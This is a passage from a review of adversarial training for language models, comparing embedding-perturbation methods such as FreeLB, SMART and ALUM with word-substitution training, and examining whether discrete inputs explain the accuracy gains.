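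They also found that FreeLB works better if dropout switches off the same units in all K steps. With a fresh selection at each step, the perturbation would be adjusted to raise the loss of a different network each time. On CoLA, which tests whether a model can tell if a sentence is grammatical, FreeLB raised the median score by 3.6 points with a fixed selection and by 1.7 with a fresh one.

### Development scores and test scores

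Zhu and colleagues evaluated FreeLB mainly on GLUE, a set of nine English-language tasks that includes CoLA. In MNLI and RTE, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. In MRPC and QQP, it decides whether two sentences or questions mean the same thing, and in STS-B, it rates how similar two sentences are. In SST-2, it classifies the sentiment of film reviews, and in QNLI, it decides whether a sentence answers a question. Researchers can score their models on a public development set as often as they like, but the test labels stay on a server that limits submissions.

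The table below gives both sets of scores for RoBERTa-large on eight tasks. The scores are accuracies, except those for CoLA and STS-B, which are correlation coefficients multiplied by 100.

| Task | Development, plain | Development, FreeLB | Test, plain | Test, FreeLB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 67.6 | 71.1 | 67.8 | 68.0 |
| RTE | 85.6 | 88.1 | 88.2 | 88.7 |
| MRPC | 90.7 | 91.4 | 89.8 | 90.8 |
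| STS-B | 92.2 | 92.7 | 92.2 | 92.4 |
| MNLI | 90.2 | 90.6 | 90.8 | 91.1 |
| QQP | 92.2 | 92.6 | 90.2 | 90.3 |
| QNLI | 94.7 | 95.0 | 98.9 | 98.8 |
| SST-2 | 96.6 | 96.8 | 96.7 | 96.8 |

The average gain over the eight tasks is 1.1 points on the development sets and 0.3 on the test sets. The gain shrank most on CoLA, from about 3.5 points on the development set to 0.2 on the test set. The overall GLUE test score, which summarises all nine tasks, rose from 88.5 to 88.8.

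One likely reason is that the test entries are ensembles. Zhu and colleagues combined seven models for each task, and the plain RoBERTa entry was also an ensemble. Combining models cancels some of the errors that vary between training runs. If FreeLB corrects some of the same errors, an ensemble of plain models already has part of FreeLB's benefit.

Another reason is that FreeLB adds three settings to tune (ε, α and K). Zhu and colleagues report the best combination for each task, with ε ranging from 0.15 to 0.6, and mostly kept RoBERTa's published settings for everything else. Trying more combinations makes it more likely that one will happen to suit a small development set.

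Fine-tuning is also sensitive to the random seed, which determines, among other things, the order of the training examples. Across five runs that differed only in the seed, plain RoBERTa's scores had a standard deviation of 1.7 points on RTE and 1.3 on CoLA, while FreeLB's had 1.2 on RTE and 0.9 on CoLA. Judging by these spreads, the development gain on CoLA is about four standard errors, too large to be due to the seed. The gain on RTE is about two standard errors, and those on MRPC and SST-2 are one to one and a half, which chance could easily produce.

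In a separate comparison of individual models, FreeLB beat the plain model by only 1.5 points on CoLA, because the plain model did well, scoring 69.9. On MRPC, FreeLB was half a point behind.

The results for BERT-base, a smaller model, come from the test server, and FreeLB's do not use an ensemble. The overall score rose from 78.3 to 79.4, with gains of 3.7 points on RTE, 2.4 on CoLA and 1.1 on MNLI. Accuracy on MRPC fell from 84.8% to 83.5%. An average gain of about one point, with an occasional loss, is probably the best single estimate of what FreeLB adds to a model of that generation.

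Other benchmarks gave similar results. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the gain was 1.3 points on the development set but 0.1 points over the published RoBERTa score on the test set. On ARC, a set of school science questions, test accuracy rose by 0.7 points on the easy questions and 0.9 on the hard ones.

Zhu and colleagues attribute the improvement to greater invariance, meaning that the loss changes less when the embeddings move. For each development example, they used a 2,000-step attack to search nearby embeddings for the largest increase in loss. The median increase was lower for FreeLB than for the plain model on all three tasks they examined, by 41% on RTE, 77% on CoLA and 65% on MRPC. But FreeLB's model was less accurate than the plain one on MRPC, so greater invariance does not guarantee greater accuracy.

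### SMART: a penalty on changes in the output

Jiang, He and colleagues (2019), in *SMART*, kept the ordinary loss on unaltered text and added a smoothness penalty:

$$\min_\theta\; L(\theta) + \lambda\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_{\lVert \tilde x_i - x_i\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} \ell_s\big(f_\theta(\tilde x_i),\, f_\theta(x_i)\big)$$

Here x_i is the embedded text, f gives the model's predicted probabilities, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. For classification, ℓ_s is the sum of the Kullback–Leibler divergences in both directions, so the penalty is closely related to Miyato and colleagues' virtual loss. Jiang and colleagues applied it only to labelled examples, so extra unlabelled text can't explain their gains.

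No embedding value may change by more than 0.00001, so the total perturbation to a 50-token text is at most about 0.002, roughly a hundred times less than in FreeLB.

SMART has a second component, Bregman proximal point optimisation, which doesn't alter the inputs. It penalises large changes in the model's predictions on the training data from one update to the next. Jiang and colleagues wanted to stop fine-tuning from overwriting what the model learned in pretraining, which is a risk because pretrained models are large and task datasets are often small.

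Fine-tuning BERT-base with each component alone and with both gave these development scores, which are accuracies except for MRPC, where they are F1 scores (an average of precision and recall):

| Task | Plain BERT | Proximal updates only | Smoothness penalty only | Both (SMART) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 84.5 | 84.8 | 85.4 | 85.6 |
| RTE | 63.5 | 70.8 | 71.2 | 71.2 |
| QNLI | 91.1 | 91.3 | 91.6 | 91.7 |
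| SST-2 | 92.9 | 92.8 | 92.9 | 93.0 |
| MRPC | 89.0 | 90.8 | 91.2 | 91.3 |

The gain of 7.7 points on RTE is among the largest in this literature, but proximal updates alone produced 7.3 of them, and adding the adversarial penalty contributed only 0.4 more. Plain fine-tuning evidently performed poorly on this small dataset, and either method alone fixed the problem. On MNLI, which has far more training data, the penalty alone added 0.9 points and proximal updates alone added 0.3, so the perturbation itself seems to help there.

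With RoBERTa, SMART scored 92.0% on the RTE development set and 87.9% on the test set. The plain RoBERTa entry scored 88.2% on the test set, but it had the advantage of being an ensemble. Jiang and colleagues also report test accuracies for single BERT-base models on two datasets outside GLUE, which allow a more even comparison. SMART raised accuracy from 90.8% to 91.1% on SNLI and from 92.0% to 93.2% on SciTail, both of which test whether one sentence follows from another.

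### ALUM: perturbing embeddings during pretraining

FreeLB and SMART perturb embeddings only during fine-tuning. In *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models*, Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2020) introduced ALUM, which perturbs them during pretraining. ALUM uses nearly the same objective as SMART, with one gradient step per batch, but drops the proximal updates. Instead, it trains the model in the ordinary way first, then switches to the adversarial objective.

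BERT's pretraining hides some of the words in a text and trains the model to guess them. Liu and colleagues found that penalizing changes in the model's predictions worked better for this task than attacking the loss for the correct answer. They point out that several words would often fit in place of the hidden one. For example, "good" and "great" are both reasonable after "the film was", and an attack that treats one of them as the only correct answer trains the model on a questionable label.

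Perturbation slows each training step, so an adversarially pretrained model uses more computing time than a plain one trained for the same number of steps. To control for this, Liu and colleagues compared ALUM with two plain BERT-base models, one trained for 1 million steps and the other for 1.6 million, which took about as long as ALUM. ALUM trained for 1 million steps, the last 500,000 of them adversarial. They fine-tuned all three models in the ordinary way. SQuAD, in the table below, is a test of answering questions about a passage, and its version 2.0 includes questions that have no answer.

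| Development set | Plain, 1 million steps | Plain, 1.6 million steps | ALUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 1.1 (F1) | 88.5 | 89.6 | 90.8 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (F1) | 76.5 | 77.8 | 80.2 |
| MNLI (accuracy) | 84.5 | 85.0 | 85.8 |

Longer training explains between a third and a half of ALUM's advantage over the first model. The remaining 0.8 to 2.4 points appear to come from the perturbation, though there was only one pretraining run of each kind. All three models were fine-tuned the same way, so the perturbation can't have helped by preventing problems during fine-tuning, as it may have done on RTE.

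Gains were smaller for RoBERTa, which had already trained on much more text. Liu and colleagues continued its pretraining for 100,000 steps. Ordinary continued training raised the large model's accuracy on MNLI only from 90.2% to 90.3%, while ALUM raised it to 90.9%. On the other GLUE tasks in their comparison, ALUM's effect on the large model ranged from a gain of 0.7 points on RTE to a loss of 0.3 on STS-B. For the smaller RoBERTa-base, the score on CoLA did not change.

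Perturbing embeddings in both pretraining and fine-tuning helped a little more. Fine-tuning the adversarially pretrained RoBERTa with SMART raised test accuracy from 93.0% to 93.4% on SNLI and from 96.3% to 96.8% on SciTail.

Liu and colleagues offer two untested hypotheses about why adversarial training raises accuracy in language but lowers it in vision. Adversarial pretraining on unlabelled text may reconcile accuracy with robustness, and perturbed embeddings may tend to stay closer to inputs that really occur.

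### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent work often uses embedding perturbation as one component of a larger system, which makes its effect hard to isolate. *Gradient Masters at BLP-2025 Task 1* (Hoque, Rahman and Hossain, 2025) is an exception. It reports results for three pretrained models fine-tuned to detect hate speech in Bangla YouTube comments, with and without a one-step attack on the embeddings. The results allow ten comparisons on a test set of 10,200 comments, across two tasks and with or without a program that standardises spelling. The attack raised the score in seven comparisons and lowered it in three, with a median change of about 0.2 points.

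The largest change in those comparisons was a rise from 68.1 to 73.3. A bad baseline run probably explains more of that rise than the perturbation does, because the same model had scored 71.2 with simpler training. Most of the other changes are around half a point or less, and Hoque and colleagues report no repeated runs with different seeds, so the results are compatible with a small benefit or none.

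Shaikh, Naqi and colleagues (2026), in *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, trained a model to judge whether arguments are logically valid, regardless of their content. On English arguments with irrelevant premises mixed in, adding FreeLB to their combination of losses raised accuracy from 97.89% to 99.47%. The scores differ by multiples of about 0.53 points, which implies a test set of roughly 190 arguments, so the gain amounts to three more correct answers. The model trained without any of the additional losses scored 98.95%, one correct answer fewer than the version with FreeLB.

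Shaikh and colleagues also tried replacing FreeLB with a penalty that takes less compute. The penalty trains the model to give the same answer to an argument and to a more complicated wording of it. Accuracy was again 99.47%, and they left FreeLB out of the final system. As with proximal updates on RTE, a method without adversarial search did as well as adversarial training.

*Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (Abouzaid, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger gains. It applied FreeLB to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 as a baseline for its own method. Clean accuracy rose from 51.8% to 76.3% on FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, and from 52.6% to 82.1% on a test of social reasoning. None of the controlled experiments described above found gains nearly this large, and it is unclear how much of the same fine-tuning the undefended model had received. The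 gains probably come more from fine-tuning than from perturbation.

The same experiments show that adversarial training can regularise a model without defending it against attacks. On clean CommonsenseQA questions, FreeLB reached 74.1% accuracy, 6 points above the undefended model's 68.1%. When an attacker altered characters and swapped words in the questions, FreeLB's accuracy fell to 22.1%, 26 points below the undefended model's 48.0%. Training on continuous perturbations had not prepared the model for changes to the text.

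Other researchers use embedding perturbation mainly for robustness. In *Small Data, Big Noise*, Cohen, Simai and Shaham (2026) find that with little training data and noisy test text, perturbation helps methods that fine-tune only a small fraction of a model's parameters considerably more than it helps full fine-tuning. *A Robust and Explainable Transformer-Based Framework for Phishing Email Detection* (2025) sets ε to 0.01 for its classifier after preliminary tuning, to gain robustness without losing clean accuracy.

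Adversarial training can also fail. *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (2025) reports failures in toxic-comment classifiers trained with one-step embedding attacks. BERT's score dropped from 42.7% to 10.9% between the third and fourth passes through the training data, and RoBERTa's collapsed after the first. The paper attributes this to a few attention heads, the units that relate words to one another, dominating the gradient. The attack would then have kept perturbing embeddings in the directions they were most sensitive to, making the model rely on those heads even more.

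## Does training on real word substitutions also raise accuracy?

Training on text with real word substitutions sometimes raises clean accuracy, usually by less than a point, and often lowers it. In two of the three studies that compare it directly with embedding perturbation, embedding perturbation gave higher clean accuracy. This is some evidence against Mao and colleagues' discrete-input explanation, because only word substitution produces text that a person might write.

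### Building an altered text

A substitution method needs a synonym dictionary, a context filter, a cap on the number of swaps and a search procedure, and Ivgi and Berant use all four.

Their dictionary lists candidate synonyms for each word, but many candidates fit only some sentences. For instance, "similar" can't replace "like" when "like" is a verb. The filter rejects a swap if it changes the part of speech, makes the text much less predictable to the language model GPT-2, or shifts the meaning of the surrounding 15 words too far, as measured by another model. The cap limits the attacker to changing 10% of the words.

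For short texts, this leaves few possible attacks. The average text in their SST-2 data has nine words, about three of which have permitted synonyms. The cap allows one swap, so a program can try all six or seven altered versions. An average IMDB review has 97 replaceable words with 3.6 synonyms each, and changing up to 25 of them gives roughly 10³⁷ versions.

The search looks for the version of the text that most lowers the model's probability for the correct label. A greedy search makes the best single swap, then the next best, and never goes back, which can lead to a dead end. In an example from Ivgi and Berant, the best initial swap lowers the probability to 0.60 and the second-best lowers it to 0.65, but only the second-best leads to a text that the model gets wrong. Their best-first search keeps all the partly altered texts in a queue, so it can return to the second-best swap later.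 It also chooses which word to replace before it chooses the synonym, which takes about 100 runs of the model per swap for an average IMDB review instead of 350.

### When a swap changes the right answer

Substitution training keeps the original label on the altered text, so a swap like TextFooler's replacement of "compelling" with "unconvincing" would teach the model to read criticism as praise. Ivgi and Berant also found the reverse error, in which "unwise" became "sensible" in a review that was still labeled negative.

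Other swaps make a question unanswerable. In BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, one question is whether 1 is a prime factor of every number. The original paragraph said that 1 has no prime factors, but the attack replaced "prime" with "incipient".

Ivgi and Berant checked their stricter filter by asking 25 graduate students to label original and attacked texts. The students' accuracy fell from 97.0% on the original texts to 94.4% on the attacked ones for SST-2, from 98.0% to 96.0% for IMDB and from 89.0% to 83.5% for BoolQ. The samples had only 50 to 100 texts each, but the drops suggest that even a strict filter misses some attacked texts whose labels no longer fit.

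### Attacking once or at every step

In most early work, researchers generated adversarial examples offline. They trained a model, attacked it once, and trained a new model on the original and altered texts together. The altered texts exploit the old model's weaknesses, which the new model may not share. Online training generates new examples against the current model at every step, as PGD training does with images.

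Ivgi and Berant compared the two approaches against random swaps and FreeLB. They used BERT-base for SST-2 and IMDB and RoBERTa-large for BoolQ. Their online method leaves half of each batch unaltered. They measured robust accuracy by attacking each text with TextFooler and best-first search. The table gives clean accuracy first and robust accuracy second.

| Training | SST-2 | IMDB | BoolQ | Training time on IMDB |
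|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.9 / 80.5 | 93.4 / 41.2 | 84.5 / 50.0 | 1× |
| FreeLB | 92.5 / 82.1 | 93.9 / 62.5 | 85.5 / 55.8 | 1.8× |
| One random version per text | 91.9 / 83.5 | 93.5 / 50.3 | 85.6 / 52.2 | 1.5× |
| Eight random versions per text | 91.1 / 83.3 | 93.8 / 60.9 | 86.1 / 61.3 | 8× |
| Best-first search, offline | 91.8 / 84.6 | 93.7 / 54.3 | 85.8 / 62.3 | 60× |
| Best-first search, online | 91.7 / 85.3 | 94.2 / 78.9 | 86.5 / 68.7 | 271× |

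Online search gave the best robust accuracy on every dataset and nearly doubled it on IMDB. Training on eight random versions of each text gave more robustness than offline search on IMDB and almost as much on BoolQ, with a fraction of the computation.

The results for clean accuracy are less consistent. On IMDB, online search raised accuracy by 0.8 points, compared with 0.5 for FreeLB. Little of that gain came from training on twice as many texts, because training with one random version per text also doubled the number and gained only 0.1 points. The online gain is probably real even though it comes from a single run, since ordinary training on IMDB varied by only about 0.1 points between runs.

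On BoolQ, online search raised accuracy by 2.0 points, again in a single run. Ordinary training on BoolQ varied by 1.3 points between runs, and using a single random version of each text already gained 1.1 points. On SST-2, none of the nine substitution methods that Ivgi and Berant tried beat ordinary training, while FreeLB gained 0.6 points.

### A2T: small gains in most cases

*Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* (Yoo and Qi, 2021) introduces A2T, a form of substitution training designed to use less computation. A2T makes one ordinary pass through the training data and then three adversarial ones. Before each adversarial pass, it attacks the current model until it has a new set of successful examples one-fifth the size of the training set, and it uses that set for the whole pass.

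A2T decides which words to replace first by measuring the gradient of the loss at each word's embedding. This takes one backward pass, while TextFooler deletes each word in turn and reruns the model. Attacking 1,000 IMDB reviews took 100 minutes with A2T and 288 with TextFooler. A2T picks replacements from a word's nearest neighbours in embeddings that researchers adjusted to bring synonyms together and push antonyms apart.

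Yoo and Qi trained BERT and RoBERTa three times on each of four datasets. They also measured how well each model handled text from another source by testing it on a different dataset for the same task. The A2T-MLM variant takes its replacement words from a language model instead. All figures are accuracies.

| Training data | Model | Ordinary | A2T | A2T-MLM | Other dataset, ordinary | Other dataset, A2T |
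|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | BERT | 93.97 | 94.49 | 93.05 | 92.13 (Yelp) | 92.50 |
| IMDB | RoBERTa | 95.26 | 95.57 | 94.71 | 94.09 (Yelp) | 94.41 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | BERT | 85.40 | 85.61 | 83.80 | 90.60 (Yelp) | 88.45 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | RoBERTa | 87.52 | 88.03 | 86.49 | 93.42 (Yelp) | 93.45 |
| Yelp | BERT | 96.34 | 96.68 | 95.85 | 88.31 (IMDB) | 89.24 |
| Yelp | RoBERTa | 97.26 | 97.45 | 96.84 | 91.94 (IMDB) | 91.86 |
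| SNLI | BERT | 90.29 | 90.16 | 87.87 | 73.34 (MNLI) | 73.79 |
| SNLI | RoBERTa | 91.56 | 91.16 | 88.56 | 77.66 (MNLI) | 77.88 |

A2T raised clean accuracy in six of the eight cases, by 0.2 to 0.5 points, and the average change across all eight was a gain of 0.2 points. The Rotten Tomatoes test set has only about 1,000 snippets, so the two gains there amount to two and five more correct answers.

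Both drops in accuracy were on SNLI, where the model predicts whether one sentence follows from another. Synonym swaps may be riskier in that task because small differences in meaning matter more. For example, if the first sentence mentions a dog, changing "dog" to "hound" in the second could mean that it no longer follows. In a film review, the same swap wouldn't change the sentiment.

Accuracy on the other dataset also rose in six of eight cases, but the average change was about zero, largely because BERT lost 2.2 points when trained on Rotten Tomatoes and tested on Yelp.

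Robustness improved more than accuracy. With BERT on IMDB, A2T training cut the success rate of A2T's own attack from 42.9% to 12.7% and that of TextFooler from 85.0% to 66.0%. But on Yelp, TextFooler succeeded slightly more often against the A2T-trained BERT than against the ordinary one.

### Substitutions and embeddings side by side

Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2022) made the most direct comparison in *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models*. They fine-tuned BERT on IMDB and on Rotten Tomatoes in eight ways, including ordinary training. Two of the other methods augmented the data without an attack. SSMBA has a language model rewrite parts of a text, and back-translation translates a text into another language and back. Three more methods, A2T, A2T-MLM and BERT-Attack, substituted words adversarially.

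The last two methods perturb embeddings with three PGD steps. One, labelled PGD below, trains the model to give the perturbed text its correct label. The other, labelled LDS, penalises changes in the model's prediction, much as SMART does. Attack success is the average over four word-substitution attacks, and lower is better.

| Training | IMDB accuracy | IMDB to Yelp | Rotten Tomatoes accuracy | Rotten Tomatoes to Yelp | Attack success, IMDB | Attack success, Rotten Tomatoes |
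|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.49 | 91.24 | 85.27 | 87.06 | 63.8 | 62.0 |
| SSMBA | 93.49 | 91.17 | 85.24 | 87.72 | 61.0 | 60.3 |
| Back-translation | 93.44 | 91.50 | 84.96 | 87.77 | 41.6 | 56.5 |
| A2T | 92.59 | 89.97 | 83.58 | 83.62 | 59.5 | 56.1 |
| A2T-MLM | 92.70 | 89.15 | 83.90 | 81.79 | 49.2 | 57.2 |
| BERT-Attack | 92.63 | 90.04 | 84.61 | 80.41 | 52.6 | 56.1 |
| Embeddings, LDS | 93.24 | 92.09 | 86.49 | 81.80 | 71.4 | 61.5 |
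| Embeddings, PGD | 93.80 | 92.11 | 86.59 | 88.16 | 66.2 | 60.5 |

All three substitution methods lowered clean accuracy on IMDB and Rotten Tomatoes, by 0.7 to 1.7 points. PGD on embeddings raised it by 0.3 points on IMDB and 1.3 on Rotten Tomatoes. The gap was wider on Yelp, where substitution training lowered accuracy by 1.2 to 6.7 points and PGD raised it by about one. LDS was inconsistent, losing 5.3 points when it moved from Rotten Tomatoes to Yelp.

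The table doesn't show how much results varied between runs, and a gain of 1.3 points on Rotten Tomatoes means about 13 more snippets classified correctly. The IMDB figures are more reliable because that test set has 25,000 reviews. On it, the model trained with PGD made about 78 fewer mistakes than the one trained normally, and the model trained with A2T made 225 more.

Accuracy rose here with PGD, which trains on vectors that match no text, and fell with the methods that produced text. If language models gained accuracy because they trained on altered inputs that people might really write, substitution should have beaten PGD.

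Altinisik and colleagues conclude that substitution gives better robustness and embedding perturbation gives better generalisation. Their results support the first part only when those two approaches are compared with each other. Back-translation, which uses no attack, was the most robust method on IMDB. PGD also had a total budget of 0.003, far below the 0.15 to 0.6 that FreeLB used on GLUE, so it had little chance of improving robustness.

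They suggest that adversarial training raises accuracy by making neurons more specialised, but their evidence is thin. They fine-tuned BERT to label parts of speech and checked whether the neurons most associated with each label responded to the right words. They point to adjectives, for which the match rose from 13% after ordinary training to 60% after PGD. But for past-tense verbs it fell from 100% to zero. When a classifier could use only the ten top-ranked neurons, it scored 34.2% with ordinary training, 35.3% with PGD and 38.6% with LDS, the less reliable of the two embedding methods.

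In an earlier benchmark, *Searching for an Effective Defender*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2021) reached the same conclusion about clean accuracy but a different one about robustness. They trained BERT with each of eleven defences on IMDB and on AG News, a set of news articles sorted by topic. Their version of FreeLB, FreeLB++, removes the limit on total perturbation and takes 10 to 30 steps.

| Training | AG News, clean | AG News, under TextFooler | IMDB, clean | IMDB, under TextFooler |
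|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.5 | 19.1 | 92.1 | 10.3 |
| Substitution, examples added in advance | 94.4 | 38.6 | 91.9 | 19.0 |
| FreeLB | 94.7 | 31.6 | 93.0 | 29.4 |
| FreeLB++ | 95.1 | 51.5 | 93.2 | 45.3 |
| ASCC | 92.3 | 28.2 | 87.8 | 19.4 |

Substitution again slightly lowered clean accuracy, while FreeLB raised it somewhat. FreeLB++ was more robust than substitution in five of six tests (three attacks on each of two datasets), so embedding perturbation can protect against real word swaps if the perturbation is large enough. However, substitution was at a disadvantage because its examples were generated before training. Ivgi and Berant found that searching for substitutions during training made models much more robust than generating them in advance, but neither study compares this online search with FreeLB++.

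ASCC, in the last row, combines the two approaches. *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions* (2021) introduced the method, which lets each word's embedding move anywhere in the region between the embeddings of its synonyms. A word might become a blend of 50% "good", 30% "great" and 20% "fine". The perturbation is continuous, but it can reach real words, and it can move every word in the text at once. ASCC lowered clean accuracy by 4.3 points on IMDB, more than substitution did, so a continuous perturbation doesn't guarantee a gain either.

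### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent papers mostly treat substitution training as a defence and report that it lowers clean accuracy. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (Bouri and Saoud, 2025) tests two small networks, a convolutional network and a bidirectional LSTM. ATFL, which trains on synonym swaps chosen using gradients, lowered clean accuracy on IMDB from 89.7% to 85.0% for the convolutional network and from 89.1% to 85.1% for the LSTM. On Yahoo! Answers, a set of 1.4 million questions sorted by topic, the losses were only 0.1 and 1.1 points. But accuracy on IMDB under the PWWS synonym attack rose from below 1% to 63.6% and 72.2%.

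Bouri and Saoud's own method does not train on altered inputs. It calculates an upper bound on how fast the network's output can change as the embeddings change, and penalises that bound. On IMDB, this raised clean accuracy by 0.5 points for both the convolutional network and the LSTM, and accuracy under the PWWS attack reached about 76%. On Yahoo! Answers, clean accuracy rose by 0.2 points for the convolutional network and fell by 1.7 points for the LSTM.

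*S-GBT* (2026) adds a penalty on curvature, which limits how quickly the slope can change. The convolutional network became more robust on IMDB, but its clean accuracy fell to 79.4%, ten points lower than with ordinary training. Text classifiers evidently face a trade-off similar to the one in images when training puts enough weight on robustness.

*Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness in Arabic Language Models* (2026) reports that adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by roughly 1% to 2% across five models and improved robustness most against word-level and paraphrase attacks. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a possible loss of clean accuracy as a general drawback of adversarial training for language models.

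### Are poor synonyms and weak searches to blame?

A defender of the discrete-input explanation can reply that these methods don't produce the kind of text the explanation is about. If many of the swaps change the meaning, the model is learning from wrong labels, which could cancel any benefit from realistic text.

The two versions of A2T support this reply. They share a training procedure but get their replacement words from different sources. A2T-MLM uses words that BERT predicts would fit in the gap, and a word can fit without meaning the same thing. After "the film was", "dull" fits as well as "good". In Yoo and Qi's experiments, clean accuracy rose by an average of 0.2 points with the other version and fell by an average of 1.3 with A2T-MLM, which lowered it in all eight cases. Both versions train on real words, so the difference must come from which words are used.

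Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, examined 26,600 swaps that PWWS made in news articles using WordNet, a dictionary that groups synonyms by sense. Only about 20% of the replacements had the right sense, and 75% were synonyms for a different sense of the original word. In "I highly recommend it", for example, "commend" would be a fair substitute for "recommend", but WordNet also offers "urge", from the sense of recommending a course of action.

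Chiang and Lee also examined the adjusted embeddings from which A2T draws its candidates. On average, only 0.22 of a word's 30 nearest neighbours were synonyms in the right sense, and 1.01 were synonyms in a wrong one. These figures probably exaggerate the problem for training, because Chiang and Lee counted neighbours before any filtering and WordNet leaves out many suitable substitutes. The PWWS swaps also came from successful attacks, and an attack is more likely to succeed when it changes the meaning.

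Altinisik and colleagues attribute the accuracy losses in their experiments to incorrect labels, but these can't fully explain the losses. They ran A2T with the settings Yoo and Qi proposed, and BERT lost 0.9 points on IMDB, whereas it gained 0.5 in Yoo and Qi's study. Both studies used the same source of synonyms, so some difference in the training must also matter, though it is unclear which.

Higher-quality text doesn't raise accuracy by itself either. Back-translation rewrites whole sentences and is less likely than word substitution to change their meaning. Across the two studies, it changed clean accuracy by between −0.8 and +0.3 points, with an average close to zero. It avoids most of the harm of bad substitutions but doesn't match the gains from embedding perturbation. However, it doesn't search for texts that are difficult for the model, so it tests only half of the explanation.

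Ivgi and Berant's IMDB results give some support to the complaint about weak searches. With the same filter, clean accuracy was 93.7% with offline best-first search, 93.8% with online TextFooler and 94.2% with online best-first search. Training with the strongest attack gave the largest gain and beat FreeLB. Weak search can't explain the SST-2 results, though, because the attacker there has so few options that even a simple search can try them all. Six or seven altered versions of a text may be too few to teach the model much.

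Genes would allow a cleaner test, because DNA has exact synonyms. A cell reads DNA in groups of three letters called codons, and several codons can stand for the same building block of a protein. Kuleshov, Nikishin and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces*, attacked a classifier of mouse genes by swapping only such codons, so the protein stayed the same and the label stayed correct. Accuracy fell from 94.6% to 8.9%. They then trained the classifier with Miyato and colleagues' embedding perturbations, which raised accuracy under attack to 33.9%, while clean accuracy barely changed, at 94.7%. They did not train it on the codon swaps. If training on the swaps raised clean accuracy by more than the 0.1 points gained with embedding perturbations, it would support the view that discrete adversarial training works when the synonyms are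 good enough.

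## Why would a discrete input space make the difference?

The discrete-input explanation includes three separate arguments. They rest on different facts about text and lead to different predictions, so evidence against one may not weaken the others.

One argument is that a person might really write an altered text, so training on it prepares a model for inputs it will meet. Another is that real data occupy a small region of input space, called the data manifold, and small changes to word embeddings may stay closer to it than small changes to pixels do. A third is that possible texts lie far apart, so a small continuous change can't turn one text into another, and training on such changes only makes the model smoother.

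### Practice on text that people might write

Mao and colleagues illustrate the practice argument with typos. Someone who types "terible" for "terrible" may accidentally fool a classifier, and a model trained on such errors should handle new ones better. An attacked photograph would not arise by accident, because no camera shifts thousands of pixel values in the directions given by a network's gradient.

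An experiment in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* (2018) supports this. The researchers picked 20% of the training texts at random, paraphrased words and sentences in them to mislead the model, and retrained it on both the original and altered texts. Generalisation improved in almost every case.

But the practice argument covers only methods that produce text. Yoo and Qi make the same distinction, calling training on altered inputs "vanilla" adversarial training and listing the methods of Miyato, Zhu, Jiang, Liu and their colleagues as non-vanilla. Those four methods perturb embeddings, so the argument can't explain their gains, which are the best documented.

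An altered text is realistic because of the synonym dictionary and the context filter, not because it is discrete. Every string of words is discrete, and most are nonsense. Images also change in realistic ways that are continuous, as they often do in fog or poor lighting. The practice argument is therefore about realism, and a continuous attack on images could satisfy it too.

### Staying close to real data

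Liu and colleagues proposed the manifold argument in a single sentence, suggesting that perturbing embeddings "might inadvertently bias toward on-manifold perturbation". As evidence that this would help generalisation, they cited the image experiments in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2018).

A 28-by-28 greyscale image has 784 pixel values, and most combinations of those values look like static. Pictures of letters take up a tiny part of the space of possible images. Tilting a letter or making it bolder keeps the image in that part, but brightening a background pixel that is black in every real example moves it outside.

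To test whether attacks leave the manifold, Stutz and colleagues built a dataset whose manifold they knew. It contains the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces, and a program shifts, shears, resizes and rotates each letter by known amounts. The researchers could therefore search for the settings that most closely reproduced an attacked image.

They attacked the images with PGD, allowing each pixel to change by up to 0.3. The closest image the program could produce was almost always the original, and its distance from the attacked image was about the full length of the perturbation. This means the attack left the manifold almost at right angles. If it had moved partly along the manifold, a slightly different letter would have been closer than the original. A rougher measurement on EMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters, gave the same result.

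Stutz and colleagues then attacked the settings instead of the pixels:

$$\max_{\lVert\zeta\rVert_\infty\le\eta} L\big(f(\mathrm{dec}(z+\zeta)),\,y\big)$$

Here z is the list of settings that describes an image, ζ is the change to z, η is the largest change allowed to any setting, and dec is the decoder that turns settings back into an image. For datasets without known settings, the researchers trained a separate image generator for each class, so that an altered 8 would remain an 8. The resulting attacks made changes a person could describe, such as removing the tail of an 8 or the collar of a pullover.

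They trained networks on between 250 and 40,000 images and averaged the results of five networks for each training set size. On the typeface dataset, on-manifold adversarial training lowered the test error considerably, especially when there were few training images. The gain was still clear on EMNIST but faded on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, and on photographs of faces, where the generators were less accurate. On Fashion-MNIST, adversarially chosen shifts and rotations restored the gain and worked better than random ones.

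Ordinary adversarial training had the opposite effect on the typeface dataset, where it needed about 1.5 to 2 times as many images as normal training to reach the same accuracy. Stutz and colleagues attribute this to the network having to learn noise-like patterns as well as the task.

These experiments are good evidence that realism matters, because adversarial training could raise or lower accuracy on the same images depending on whether the perturbations kept them realistic. However, the images and networks were small, and the clearest gain came where the researchers knew the manifold exactly. The perturbations that raised accuracy were continuous, so if the gains in language have the same cause, discreteness does not produce them.

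It is also doubtful that embedding perturbations stay on the manifold. The perturbed embeddings of Miyato and colleagues match no word, and each lies only a small fraction of the way from its original word to an unrelated one. The nearest real text is therefore the original, and its distance from the perturbed text is the length of the perturbation. Stutz and colleagues found the same result for pixel attacks and took it as a sign that those attacks leave the manifold.

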